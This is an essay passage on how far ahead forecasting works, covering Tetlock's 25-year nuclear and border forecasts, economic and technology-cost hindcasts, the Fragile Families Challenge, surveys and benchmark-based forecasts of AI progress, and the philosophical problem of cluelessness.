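Muehlhauser commissioned a study that aimed to judge at least 400 old forecasts, but the result disappointed him. The researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, someone predicted in 1978 that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call a near miss. According to Open Philanthropy, the study marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. The study also included forecasts that something would not happen, such as fusion power becoming a significant source of energy by 2000, even though these can't be scored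 as early or late.

Since then, Tetlock and colleagues have scored 25-year forecasts, and economists have tested statistical methods on long historical series. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, took a different approach in a 2022 tournament on risks over the next century. Because most of the outcomes will not be known for decades, it also asked the 169 participants to predict one another's forecasts. Scoring those predictions measures how well participants know each other's views, not whether the views are correct.

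### The supposed limit of five years

People often cite Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) as proof that nobody can forecast politics more than five years ahead. Tetlock encouraged this reading in *Superforecasting*, where he and Gardner wrote that in the earlier research "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out".

The scores in the 2005 book show a much gentler decline. The book compared short-term forecasts (one or two years) with long-term ones (mostly three to five). Open Philanthropy reports that the experts' calibration scores correspond to an average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies of about 15 percentage points in the short term and 16 in the long term. Their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes in the short term and 13% in the long term. For people forecasting outside their own field, those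 shares were about 14% and 13%.

Accuracy therefore fell toward chance, but it started close to chance and did not fall far. Even in the short term, the experts struggled to beat base rates for changes of leader, policy and economic performance. Only a few ten-year questions and no 25-year questions had come due by 2005. Tetlock and colleagues now say the study did not show that forecasting is futile beyond three or five years, because it had no data on this.

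A later tournament suggests that how quickly accuracy falls also depends on who is forecasting. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped run, can be scored by how often forecasters put more than 50% on the right answer. On this measure, ordinary participants did about as well as chance roughly 375 days before a question closed. "Superforecasters", whom the project had picked for their earlier accuracy, did much better than chance at 375 days, and about as well as they did at 125 days.

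### Forecasts that waited 25 years

In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people, including four specialists in nuclear weapons, to estimate how likely each of 21 potential nuclear powers was to declare that it had nuclear weapons, and to prove it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine specialists in border disputes. This group also estimated the chance that a border would change, through war, negotiation or secession, in each of 40 cases. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

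The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The baseline uses the observed frequency of change as the probability for every case, though nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Topic | Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| | Others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| | Baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
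| Borders | Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| | Others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| | Baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Over all distances, the nuclear specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. On questions about borders, the specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference too small to be meaningful.

Everyone's error grew with distance, but some of that growth reflects the fact that more happens in 25 years than in five, not a decline in foresight. Of the 42 nuclear questions (21 from each year), only one had a positive answer after five years, while five did after 25. Even the baseline's error rose about fivefold, because there were more events to miss.

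Skill scores adjust for this. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists had half the baseline's error, which is a skill score of about 0.5. The border forecasters had a skill score of about a third at five and ten years but only about 0.1 at 25, which by this measure put them close to their prediction horizon. However, the baseline was calculated with hindsight. A forecaster in 1997 could instead have assumed that nothing would change, which had an error score of 0.23 on borders at 25 years. The participants' error was about a third lower than that.

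Tetlock and colleagues estimate that error grew about 2.5 times as fast with distance on borders as on nuclear weapons. The baseline's error rose by about the same amount on both topics, so the faster growth on borders cannot come only from more borders changing.

The nuclear specialists did better mainly because they were better at telling likely cases from unlikely ones. Looking 25 years ahead, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did declare and 9% to those that did not. The others gave 52% and 13%. When the specialists put the chance of a country declaring above 50%, 23% of those forecasts were false alarms, compared with 45% for the others.

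One forecaster said in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions might reproduce most of what the specialists knew: whether the state has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, and whether allies could reassure it or outsiders could press or pay it to stop. They also suggest that scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than anyone understands what it takes to change a border.

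This is the best evidence so far of skill at 25 years, but there isn't much of it. The five positive answers concern only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea each count twice, once for 1988 and once for 1997. The comparison between groups used 126 combinations of country and period, six of them for Pakistan alone, so the statistical tests make the result look firmer than it is. There were also few specialists, and they were identified from their own descriptions of their careers.

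The researchers chose questions about variables that change slowly, to give forecasters what they call a sporting chance, and they accept that this rules out sweeping conclusions. The same people might have shown no skill on questions about elections or recessions in 2022.

Forecasters could answer only in steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1, which hid much of what they believed. They had to round to the nearest step, so 65% of all their answers were zero. A forecaster who gave South Korea a 4% chance had to write 0, while one who gave it a 9% chance had to write 0.1. The study therefore cannot show whether anyone can make such fine distinctions 25 years ahead, although many decisions about rare disasters depend on them.

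The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For a ten-year period, the nuclear specialists' average estimate was 5% and the others' was 13%. No one used a weapon, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better). One outcome cannot show which group had the better estimate, however good the specialists were at judging which countries would build a bomb.

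### Economic averages over 10, 25 and 50 years

Economists can test long-range forecasting methods without waiting, by giving a statistical model only the data that existed at some past date. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, did this for ten variables, including economic growth, inflation and interest rates, using about 150 years of data from between 7 and 18 countries, depending on the variable. In a typical case, they fitted a model to the years 1871 to 1918 and calculated a range with a 68% chance of containing the variable's average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. They repeated this until the data ran out, moving the starting date forward a year each time.

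The right model depends on how the variable behaves. Growth and inflation tend to return to a long-run average, so a suitable model assumes that more normal years will follow an unusual one. Interest rates and exchange rates can stay far from their past average for decades, so it works better to assume that the current level will last and to widen the range for longer forecasts. The table shows how often the average fell inside the 68% range for the median series, with the middle half of results in brackets.

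| Years ahead | Growth, inflation and similar variables | Interest rates, exchange rates and similar variables |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% (61–80%) | 70% (58–77%) |
| 25 | 66% (53–78%) | 72% (39–84%) |
| 50 | 54% (28–80%) | 78% (44–89%) |

At ten years, the ranges contain the actual outcome about as often as their stated probability implies. At 25 years this is still true of the median series, but some series do much worse than others, especially among interest rates and exchange rates. Lunsford and West found no well-calibrated model at 50 years. Each series contains only about two non-overlapping 50-year periods, so a good model would be hard to recognise even if one existed.

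A calibrated range may still be too wide to be useful. Lunsford and West therefore also used a score that adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing the outcome, so lower scores are better. For interest rates and similar variables, the median score of a model that assumed the current level would last was 52% of the score of a model based on the past average, rising to 83% at 25 years and 91% at 50 years. Knowing the current level thus improved forecasts less as distance grew. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement at every distance, because the past-average model gives ranges that are far too narrow for such variables.

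For growth and inflation, the better-calibrated model scored almost the same as the past average, even at ten years. A forecaster can therefore give a fairly trustworthy range for average growth over the next decade, but knowing what the economy did last year hardly improves that range.

These results show how well the models could have forecast, but a forecaster in 1918 did not have them and could not have known which would suit which variable. Lunsford and West also used figures that statisticians had since revised. Still, the models performed reasonably well over a century that included a depression and a world war, using only the past values of each variable.

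### Technology costs, where forecasters can estimate their own error

For some trends, forecasters can calculate in advance how fast their errors should grow. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied the costs of 53 technologies, which tend to fall exponentially but at different rates. They modeled each cost as a random walk with drift, meaning a steady trend plus random yearly shocks that have lasting effects.

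A simplified version shows where the error comes from. Suppose the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus an independent shock with standard deviation K. A forecaster estimates the trend from m past yearly changes and extends it h years ahead. The h future shocks, which she cannot know, add h × K² to the variance of her error. Her estimate of the yearly trend is also slightly wrong, with variance K²/m, and extending it over h years multiplies this by h². The total is

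variance of the error = K²(h + h²/m).

While the forecast distance, h, is much shorter than the span of past data, m, shocks cause most of the error, and the typical error grows with the square root of the distance. Once h is larger than m, most of the error comes from the mistaken trend, and the error grows almost in proportion to the distance. A forecaster with five years of data reaches that stage after five years, while one with 40 years of data reaches it after 40.

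Suppose K is 0.1 and the forecaster has 20 yearly changes to learn from. Her forecasts will typically be off by a factor of about 1.3 at five years, 1.9 at 20 years and 3 at 40 years. If the cost has been falling by about 10% a year, she will predict that in 20 years it will be 14% of today's, with a typical range of 7% to 25%. That range is wide, but a forecast of no change would be about seven times her central estimate. In this case, her advantage over the no-change forecast grows with distance because the trend accumulates faster than the errors do.

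Farmer and Lafond used a more realistic version in which shocks in successive years are related. They tested it by hindcasting, or making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with later data. After they adjusted the errors for distance and for how erratic each technology was, the errors followed roughly the same distribution across many technologies and distances. A forecaster can therefore use the record of all 53 technologies to judge how far to trust a forecast for one of them. They applied the method to solar panels and showed how to estimate the probability that one technology will outperform another.

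Errors of this kind grow far more slowly than errors in a chaotic system. But the calculation assumes that the trend and the size of the shocks stay the same. It does not allow for a physical limit that stops the improvement, or for a rival invention that makes the technology obsolete. People are also more likely to keep long cost records for technologies that succeeded, so the method may work less well for a new technology that may not succeed.

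### Missing data, weak models and the error that remains

A forecast may fail because its methods or data were inadequate, or because nothing anyone could have measured at the time would have made it accurate. The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 let researchers examine these possibilities on a large scale, using a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. Hundreds of researchers received almost 13,000 pieces of information about each child's first nine years and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports 160 submitted models.

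Matthew Salganik and his colleagues published the results in 2020. They scored the predictions by R², a skill score that compares their squared error with that of always predicting the average outcome. The best R² for grades was 0.19, and predictions of the other outcomes were poor too. A simple model using four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best entries.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, divide the average squared error into two parts:

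total error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people whose data are identical. A model must give all of them the same prediction, so it cannot be right about all of them. Learning error is the squared gap between the model's prediction for such a group and the group's true average. A better algorithm or data on more children can reduce learning error but not irreducible error.

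The error is "irreducible" only with these data. Adding a useful question to the survey, or predicting from age 14 instead of age nine, would lower it.

Researchers cannot work out the size of each part of the error from an R² of 0.19. With 13,000 answers per child, no two children have identical data, so researchers cannot observe how much outcomes vary among children with the same data. Lundberg and colleagues instead interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families, and chose many whose children had done much better or worse at school than the best model predicted.

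One girl, given the pseudonym Bella, had a stable early childhood and later dropped out of school after her father died. A boy given the pseudonym Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but reported 1.75. He was attending school online, and that term he had moved from the dining room, where his parents could see him, to the basement, where he played video games. His mother found out, and his grades recovered. No survey at age nine could have recorded the death of Bella's father or Charles's move to the basement.

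Other errors came from things the survey did not measure but could have, such as a child's social network, or things it measured only in coarse categories. The interviewers found cases where such details mattered, but no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall. This makes it less likely that the survey left out something obvious. But forty families are too few to determine how much of the error is irreducible, and people looking back on their lives may give too much weight to dramatic events.

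*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) notes that different teams made strikingly similar errors, and infers that some people are intrinsically hard to predict. The similarity suggests that another algorithm of the same type would not have helped. But every team had the same data, so a gap in the data would also have led them to the same mistakes.

*Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists other explanations researchers have proposed, including an incomplete theory of child development and a sample too small for machine learning. A larger sample does not always help as much as a better survey question. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which data from a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than data from a large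 government register. The survey had asked people whether they intended to have children.

Cantrell and colleagues also tested whether the six outcomes in the Challenge were unusually hard to predict. They predicted 484 outcomes for the same families, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Compared with a baseline that used only the single most informative variable, the chosen model raised R² by 0.01 for the median outcome.

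These results are provisional because the team has so far used only half of the families and is holding the rest for a final check. It also left out some newer machine-learning methods. Even so, the Challenge's poor results clearly did not come from an unlucky choice of six outcomes.

### What lengthens a prediction horizon

The most predictable of the 484 outcomes involved lasting traits or circumstances. The models best predicted whether the child's main carer was married to the other parent (R² of 0.63), and also did well on the child's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53). Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the child. The difference may arise because adults' lives are more settled, although the study cannot confirm this.

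Lasting conditions help simple methods more than complicated ones. A model with two variables, the child's sex and height for age at nine, predicted height at 15 almost as well as the best of the thousands of models. Persistence can even be mistaken for insight. A scientist's h-index, the largest number h such that h of her papers have at least h citations each, can never fall. *Predictability of Complex Systems* points out that this is the main reason models seem to predict future h-indexes well, rather than any ability to identify who will do important work.

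Averages are usually easier to predict than single events, as with the July temperature. Among the 484 outcomes, measures that combined several survey questions had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the rest. One bad term would have had less effect on the accuracy of a forecast of Charles's average grade over several years. The economic ranges that remained fairly reliable at 25 years were also for an average over the whole period. A range for the 25th year alone would have had to be wider.

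A horizon can also be long when change depends on a few conditions that forecasters can observe and that take years to bring about. A country needs fissile material, engineers and a motive before it tests a nuclear bomb, and specialists can look for all three. A border, by contrast, may move because a government falls unexpectedly. Combining forecasts also helps. In the 25-year study, the average of many people's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's at every distance, and the gain was largest at 25 years.

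How far ahead forecasting works depends on the subject. Weather forecasts lose their skill within weeks, while the nuclear specialists' forecasts still showed some skill at 25 years. When an event is too far ahead to forecast, a forecaster can sometimes forecast a condition that must come before it.

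## How well AI progress has been forecast

Forecasts of human-level AI are as old as the field, but almost none of the long-range ones can be scored, because the event has not clearly happened. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions made since 1950 of when it would arrive. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. They concluded that expert and non-expert predictions were indistinguishable. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern.

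The comparison with non-experts rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the data contain no column for expertise. The column that Armstrong and Sotala apparently used recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. A researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, while a layman who relied on an expert's opinion counted as an expert. Five people, including Irving Good, appeared in both groups. Armstrong later sorted the predictions by who had made them:

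| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differed, but this does not show that any of them was more accurate. People who think human-level AI is close are more likely to make a career of it, which may be why the first group was so optimistic. The wide disagreement remains, and so does the popularity of dates about twenty years away. Predicting such dates is a hard habit to refute, because someone who does so every decade may eventually be right.

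Armstrong and Sotala had good reason to expect poor forecasts of human-level AI, whoever made them. People develop expert judgment when they quickly learn whether they were right, but these forecasters may never find out during their careers.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals, rather than relying on predictions that people chose to publish. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which had 738 and 2,778 respondents. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives results from a fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

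Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which the survey calls "full automation of labor". The table gives the year by which the combined answers to each question reach a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
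|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for automating all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, yet it is always more than half a century later. Sarma and colleagues say full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay. But both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so this explains the gap only if many of them ignored the instruction.

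Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. One possibility is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of a very hard case may give a later date than someone who is asked only about "every task".

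Smaller changes in wording also affect the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the years in which they expected the chance of AI being able to do a task to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance at fixed distances, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023, the answers implied a 50% chance of AI being able to do every task within 17 years under the first wording and within 34 years under the second.

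The published dates also depend on statistical choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps take judgement. If a respondent gave chances only for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, her forecast for 2116, which was 93 years away, comes from the shape of the fitted curve.

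These gaps suggest that many researchers have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked. Changing the question's wording shifts the answer by more than fifty years, while the forecast date for AI doing every task moved by only 19 years over eight years of AI research. A planner should therefore not treat 2042 as a measurement of what the field believes. The change between surveys is more informative than any single date, because AI Impacts kept the wording nearly constant.

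Changes in the forecasts between surveys also need careful interpretation. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when researchers re-surveyed 2016 respondents in 2019, their combined date for AI being able to do every task had moved from 2062 to 2076. In later surveys, the forecasts moved earlier. In 2023, the date for every task moved 13 years earlier, but the dates for 32 narrower milestones moved only one year earlier on average, so respondents do not seem to have derived the distant date from the nearer ones. Only about 10% of those invited in 2024 replied, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues used to recruit respondents.

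Some of the nearer-term forecasts can already be checked. In 2022 the respondents expected AI to write simple Python code by around 2027, and in 2023 they changed this to 2025. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, judges that AI could perhaps do this in 2023 and certainly could by 2024. AI may therefore have already reached the milestone when the respondents made their 2023 estimate.

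Researchers also disagree about how much has happened already. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a poll that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Of 103 researchers, 22% said that artificial general intelligence already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. Just over half thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small and may not be representative, but if informed people cannot agree whether artificial general intelligence already exists, the question of when it will arrive fails the clairvoyance test.

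### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts of test scores over one to three years are much easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk included several questions about AI that came due in mid-2025. The institute reports that both the subject experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to AI systems doing at least as well as they did.

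| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21% | 9% |
| MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 25% | 7% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 9% | 2% |

The experts did better here, but both groups were surprised every time. Advances in the same kind of language model drove all four results, so they are closer to one large miss than to four independent ones. Still, they show that general forecasting skill did not carry over well to a field where the rate of change was itself changing.

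The institute has since set up LEAP, a standing panel that surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and others each month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

Such numbers are easy to misread. In one of the panel's longer-range results, the average panelist expected 23% of the panel to say, in 2030, that events had most closely followed a scenario of rapid progress. The report at first presented this as a 23% probability of that scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after a reader objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The two statements can differ greatly, because a panelist could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of her colleagues to describe it as rapid.

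Forecasters did better over a single year. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviews predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and many expected human-level AI soon. The last two columns compare the error of their median forecast with the error of a baseline that assumes nothing changes.

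| Question | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human expert reference = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
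| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | $14.4bn | $25.7bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The forecasters beat the baseline on all five benchmarks, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held down scores on that test, but an audit OpenAI published in February 2026 makes it more plausible that they did. The audit found faulty tests in at least 59% of 138 problems that models often failed, or about 16% of all 500 problems. It might therefore have been hard to score much above 84% legitimately, and part of the forecasters' error may be due to the benchmark.

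They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving a 60% chance of a rise for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score was about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

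Accurate forecasts for one year do not show who is right about the next twenty. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecaster in one group expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030. Epoch AI found that forecasters in the group who expected this by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about how well those scores measure the ability to replace a human worker.

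The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, which it published in April 2025. The scenario describes, a few months at a time, how AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. In early 2026 the project judged that most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule and that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a milestone predicted for 24 months after publication would take about 37 months.

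That is a respectable result for such a specific scenario, and much closer than a forecast of little change would have been. But the writers graded their own scenario before its boldest events were due, and the 65% averages very different quantities. Like many older forecasts, the scenario also gives no probabilities to score.

### A date that moved later while capability rose

The forecast date for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast thousands of questions, moved much closer over several years. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus estimates for general AI fell from about 50 years away to about five. Between August 2025 and July 2026, however, the date for weakly general AI moved later, to August 2028.

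Measured AI capability rose quickly between August 2025 and March 2026. METR's task horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. It was about three and a half hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and at least 16 hours for a model that METR evaluated in March 2026.

Both movements can be reasonable. A forecaster who always gives an event a 50% chance of happening within the next two years will push her median date back by a year for each year that passes without it, even if she has learned nothing discouraging. The Metaculus question also requires one system to pass an unusual combination of tests, including the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and a Turing test of the kind used in a contest that has since lapsed. Companies have little reason to attempt that combination, so the date depends partly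 on whether anyone tries. Some forecasters may also have been too optimistic in 2025.

A Metaculus date is a crowd's forecast of when one set of conditions will be met. It can move later even while AI systems improve, so anyone who cites it as a summary of AI progress is likely to misread it.

### Projecting task horizons three years ahead

Many forecasters prefer to extrapolate a measured quantity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives two rates of growth from the same table of models. Since 2019, the task horizon had doubled about every 196 days. Since 2024, it had doubled about every 89 days. If T is the doubling time in days, three years of growth multiply the horizon by

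2^(1,095/T).

The table applies this to Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest task horizon in METR's January table, at 320 minutes. The calculations use a 40-hour working week and a 2,000-hour working year.

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth | Task horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 5.6 | about 50-fold | about six weeks of work |
| 89 days | 12.3 | about 5,000-fold | about 13 years of work |

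The two projections, six-week tasks and 13-year tasks, differ by a factor of a hundred only because one includes data from before 2024 and the other doesn't. A system that could do six-week tasks half the time would be a very capable assistant. It is hard to say what a 13-year task for one person would be, or how anyone would test a machine on it.

The fit to past data does not settle the choice. Starting in 2024 makes sense if something lasting changed then, such as how companies train models to reason. But an analyst who picks the starting year after seeing growth speed up may mistake a temporary burst for a new trend. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that METR's horizon for 80% success was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the horizon would grow about 500-fold in three years, which lies between the other two figures.

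Small corrections also grow when a trend is extended. In March 2026 METR fixed a problem in its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If the correction lowered the end of a two-year trend by the full 20% and left the beginning unchanged, extending the trend for three more years would give about 3,600-fold growth instead of 5,000-fold, a reduction of more than a quarter.

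METR also says that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Starting from 320 minutes, the projection passes that limit after about five months at the faster rate and ten at the slower, so METR would need new tasks to check most of the three-year projection. The March 2026 measurement was the last that clearly helped distinguish between the two rates. By then, about four months after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, the projected horizon was about 8 hours at the slower rate and about 14 at the faster. The measured horizon of at least 16 hours favours the faster rate, but one model at the limit of what the tasks can measure is weak evidence about the next three years.

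The rate of progress could also change again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from 2018 to 2024, which would triple the pace. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters.

Measured AI progress also varies widely by task. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary occupations. In the second quarter of 2024, the models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 they succeeded on more than 70%. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, where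 success means work of minimally sufficient quality.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A rise from 60% to 70% takes the odds of success from 1.5 to about 2.3. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the success rate will reach about 92% in early 2030. This rise is much more gradual than METR's curve, partly because a success rate cannot exceed 100% while a task horizon has no upper limit. The tasks also differ, since METR mostly uses software and research problems that a program can check. On those, the best models of early 2024 managed only tasks of a few minutes. A claim that AI can do "one-hour tasks" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tasks and what standard it refers to.

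### Capability, deployment and social effects

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between what AI systems can do, how widely people use them, and what that use does to society. A forecaster can be right about one and wrong about another. In the 2025 survey, the same forecasters predicted FrontierMath scores almost exactly, predicted about half the actual revenue, and expected more than three times the actual level of public concern.

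Benchmarks were probably the easiest to forecast because forecasters had frequent scores to extrapolate. Deployment also depends on prices, regulation, how fast firms reorganise and whether customers trust the product. The revenue figure shows that forecasters can allow too much for these obstacles. The revenue forecast was too low partly because its starting figure was several months old. But Epoch AI calculates that even threefold growth from the corrected figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew nearly fivefold.

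Revenue is also only one measure of use. According to Portfolio, the LEAP experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. Actual use could exceed both estimates even without a new model, since people are still learning to use the existing ones, or fall short of both even if benchmark scores keep rising.

Forecasts of social effects have the weakest record to draw on. When forecasters predicted public concern, their error was several times what it would have been if they had assumed no change. Some had expected job losses and safety worries to make technology a leading public issue within the year. People's responses to AI also depend on what else is happening, and published forecasts may change those responses, as the earlier examples of reflexivity showed.

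The most serious forecasts about AI cannot be checked in time to be useful. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the 2024 survey, the median was 10%, and the average was 18% because some people gave much higher figures. The median may have doubled in about a year because of new evidence, a change in who replied, or the habit of answering in round numbers, and there is no series of past cases that could show which.

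## Whether an unforeseeable future leaves any reason to act

Someone deciding how to do good faces a forecasting question that nobody will ever score: whether her act will make the whole future better or worse than the alternative would. Some philosophers argue that she can't answer it, in three steps:

1. The long-run effects of almost any act are far larger in total than its foreseeable effects.
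2. Nobody can foresee those long-run effects.
3. Therefore nobody can tell which of two acts has better consequences overall.

Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness. It is most awkward for consequentialists, who hold that whether an act is right depends only on how its consequences compare with those of the alternatives. Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, used it as an objection to their view. In his example, a bandit raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC and spares a pregnant woman out of pity. One of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. The bandit's mercy may have been a disaster overall, or it may have prevented something worse, because different people would have been born if he had killed her.

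The problem isn't confined to consequentialists. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), points out that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

### Why small acts have large effects

Most acts are less dramatic than the bandit's, but their effects need not fade. Greaves argues this in reply to the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who compared remote consequences to the fading ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. In Greaves's example, someone stops to help an old woman across a road. Both then reach every later point of their journeys at a slightly different time, and they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a few seconds' delay will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and the child's descendants do is then partly an effect of helping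 the old woman.

Some of these effects will be good and others bad, so they will only partly cancel out. If n independent effects are each worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average size of their total is about 0.8√n, which is 8 for 100 effects and 80 for 10,000. As the number of effects grows, the total soon exceeds the value of one safe crossing. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping will turn out better than not helping.

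### When unknown effects cancel

Greaves nevertheless thinks the helper has a good reason to help. The helper can still compare expected values without knowing what will happen. Suppose a safe crossing is worth 1, the unforeseeable effects will be worth either +M or −M, and p is the probability that they will be good. The expected value of helping is

1 + (2p − 1)M.

If p is 50%, this equals 1 however large M is. The unforeseeable effects will probably determine which act turns out better, but they give her no reason to prefer either.

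Greaves argues that p should be 50% here because the possibilities are symmetrical. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does.

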